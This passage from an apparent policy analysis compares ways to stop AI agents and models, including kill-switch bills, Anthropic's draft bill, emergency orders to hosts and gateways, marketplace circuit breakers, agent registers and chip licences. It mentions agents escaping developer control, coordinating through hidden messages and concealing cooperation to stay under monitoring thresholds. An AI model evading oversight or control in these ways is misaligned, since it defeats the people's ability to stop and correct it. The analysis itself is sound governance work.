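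The Fable withdrawal suggests that rejecting the bill would not prevent political misuse, because an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models without any kill-switch law. Under the bill, a company would at least have a deadline for an answer, a court to appeal to and a report to Congress. But the bill would leave export controls as they are, so an administration could still choose whichever power had fewer legal safeguards. It probably could not have used the bill against Fable, because a way around a model's safeguards does not obviously fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

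Another common objection to kill switches is that they hurt everyone who depends on the same provider. The bill only partly addresses this. When writing the rules, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill does not make any of these measures compulsory, and it would not provide a backup for a hospital that had none.

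### Making the government go to court

Anthropic's draft bill would prevent another order like the one against Fable. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.

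Anthropic would have had a good chance of keeping Fable available under these rules, because it later showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. The rules would therefore make false stops less common but missed stops more common. The break-in at Hugging Face involved both an escape and a cyberattack, but nothing suggests that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. The draft would also give evaluators up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the government, which is longer than the roughly 60 hours Hugging Face took to cut off the agents.

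Safety advocates attacked the draft soon after Politico published it on October 16. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the judge must consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but is not told to consider the harm of leaving it available. A judge who took this literally would weigh only the harm of blocking a model and so would never block one. Judges probably wouldn't go that far, since the government must prove a catastrophic risk before they can block anything, but the draft could easily be changed to tell them to consider both harms.

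The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and accept payment from the companies they assess. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. That could leave the government with weak evidence when it most needs to justify a stop.

Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government that has targeted it. That may be true, but a company that lost two models to an unpublished order has a legitimate reason to want a judge involved.

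The draft would also override some state AI laws and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", that the company will revise it, and that the draft does not include everything Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company is dealing with details and has not acknowledged the central fault.

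The same dispute has affected Senate talks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a report that the three had nearly agreed on an advanced AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions.

### Orders that reach hosts and gateways

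All three bills deal mainly with the company behind a model. Perez would instead require everyone who controls a site where an agent can be stopped to maintain a working way to stop it, and to do so when ordered. The supervising agency could send emergency orders to companies that rent out computing power, host models or run the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools.

The agency could order a stop when serious harm is imminent, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it would have to wait for an incident. Each order would identify the activity to stop and affect other users as little as possible. It would also give reasons, state what must happen before a restart and who may certify it, and expire soon. Those affected would get a prompt review.

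The PAUSE Act, an unsuccessful California bill on companion chatbots, included a specific restart condition. If a user gave credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a person had read the exchange and decided what to do. That person would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so the company would still have been reviewing its own chatbot.

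Perez also wants the companies involved to agree, before anyone deploys an agent, on a binding plan for stopping it. The café chain could sign one with its model provider, its hosting company and the marketplace. The plan would specify who stops new orders, who cancels old ones and whom to call at night. But the chain could not sign one with the cup maker, because it doesn't know the cup maker is involved. On the open web, an agent may deal with hundreds of companies that its deployer never expected, so a plan can cover the systems the agent runs on much more easily than the systems it affects.

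Two more of Perez's proposals would reduce the harm when a stop fails or comes late. One is a delay before certain actions become irreversible. For example, the marketplace could hold unusually large orders for 30 minutes before passing them on. If the chain noticed the fault within that time, it could cancel every repeated order before the cup maker bought any board. Genuine urgent orders would also have to wait, so Perez would limit the delay to actions whose potential harm justifies it.

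The other proposal would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments. This addresses the worry about shared providers better than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act, because it would also help when a provider failed by accident. But it would be expensive, because staff would have to practise work they normally leave to agents.

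The scheme's main weakness is that it gives one agency so much to do. Perez acknowledges that the agency would need a way to reach every site, put the stops in the right order and confirm that each had worked. Dividing the job among several agencies would make coordination even harder. Hosting companies and gateway operators abroad might also ignore a stop order.

### Shared rules and circuit breakers

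Companies could do some of this without an emergency agency by accepting common rules when they join a marketplace. The operator would enforce these rules, which could include the automatic limits and pauses that Reid and colleagues suggest. These would work as circuit breakers for a whole population of agents. Review and time limits would depend on the contract, so a small café chain might have to accept whatever terms a large marketplace offered.

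The case for automatic limits is strongest when problems develop faster than people can respond. Reid and colleagues list this among the ways human oversight can fail, along with agents that coordinate through hidden messages. But a circuit breaker responds only to what it measures, so agents that concealed their cooperation could stay below its threshold. Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight techniques rely on features of today's models that may not last.

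Nenad Tomašev and co-authors at Google DeepMind have proposed a more ambitious version. Their *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses markets in which agents trade inside a sandbox, with limits on what can pass between it and the human economy. Their *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests such markets as a safeguard against groups of ordinary agents that together become much more capable than any one of them. For the cup orders, these limits would matter more than the breaker, because they could keep a mistaken order from reaching a real factory. But requiring people to approve every transfer between the two would remove much of the reason for letting agents trade.

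Voluntary rules also bind only the members who stay. Perez quotes a member of the coalition against the Conficker botnet, who said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have quit. A marketplace can expel a member, but a seller that can choose among several marketplaces may prefer the one with the loosest limits.

### Registers and chips that need permission

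In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026) proposes official registration for AI agents. If officials suspended an agent's registration, companies that checked the register could refuse to deal with the agent, whichever model it ran on, and nobody would have to find its server.

How quickly a suspension took effect would depend on how often companies checked the register. If the marketplace updated its copy once a day, a suspended agent that placed an order every two minutes could place up to 720 more. Criminals would probably not register their agents, so the scheme would work only if companies refused to deal with unregistered ones. Perez notes that a suspension under Hadfield's proposal would have no time limit. For a small firm that relied on one agent, that could be worse than an emergency order that expired within days.

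In a 2024 proposal that Perez cites, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security suggest adding a security module to the chips that run AI models. A chip would work only while it had a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew regularly.

Perez thinks this could partly solve the problem of companies judging their own triggers, but only if the right people decide on renewals and have good evidence. The length of the licence is also hard to set. With a 30-day licence, a regulator that refused to renew might wait up to 30 days for the chip to stop. A one-day licence would be much faster, but if the renewal system failed for a day, it could stop every chip that depended on it. That would make the system an obvious target for attackers and for governments wanting to pressure other countries.

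Refusing to renew a licence might make sense if a whole data centre were running a dangerous model, but not if a single agent on shared chips were faulty. It also wouldn't affect chips sold without the module.

### How far each scheme would reach

The schemes differ greatly in how many companies' agents they could stop at once.

| Scheme | What it could stop | Does it reach agents from several vendors? |
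|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One company's system, or one account or pattern of use | Only with a separate order to each company |
| SB 1047 | A developer's own model and the versions it controls | No |
| Anthropic's draft | One model | Only with a separate court case for each model |
| Perez's orders | Agents, through their hosts, gateways and models | Yes, where the agency has jurisdiction |
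| Shared rules | Any member's agents, inside the shared environment | Yes, among members |
| Registration | Registered agents, wherever companies check the register | Yes |
| Renewable chip licences | Everything that runs on the chips | Yes, along with everyone else's work |

Broad reach alone would not be enough to stop the cup orders. Anthropic's draft allows a stop only for dangers far greater than these orders pose. The AI Kill Switch Act does not always require harm, but a misunderstood reply does not obviously fit any of its four kinds of incident. Perez's emergency orders would probably not apply either, because they require serious, imminent harm. Only the marketplace's own rules would be likely to stop the cup orders the same morning, and they could not stop bookings the wholesaler already had.
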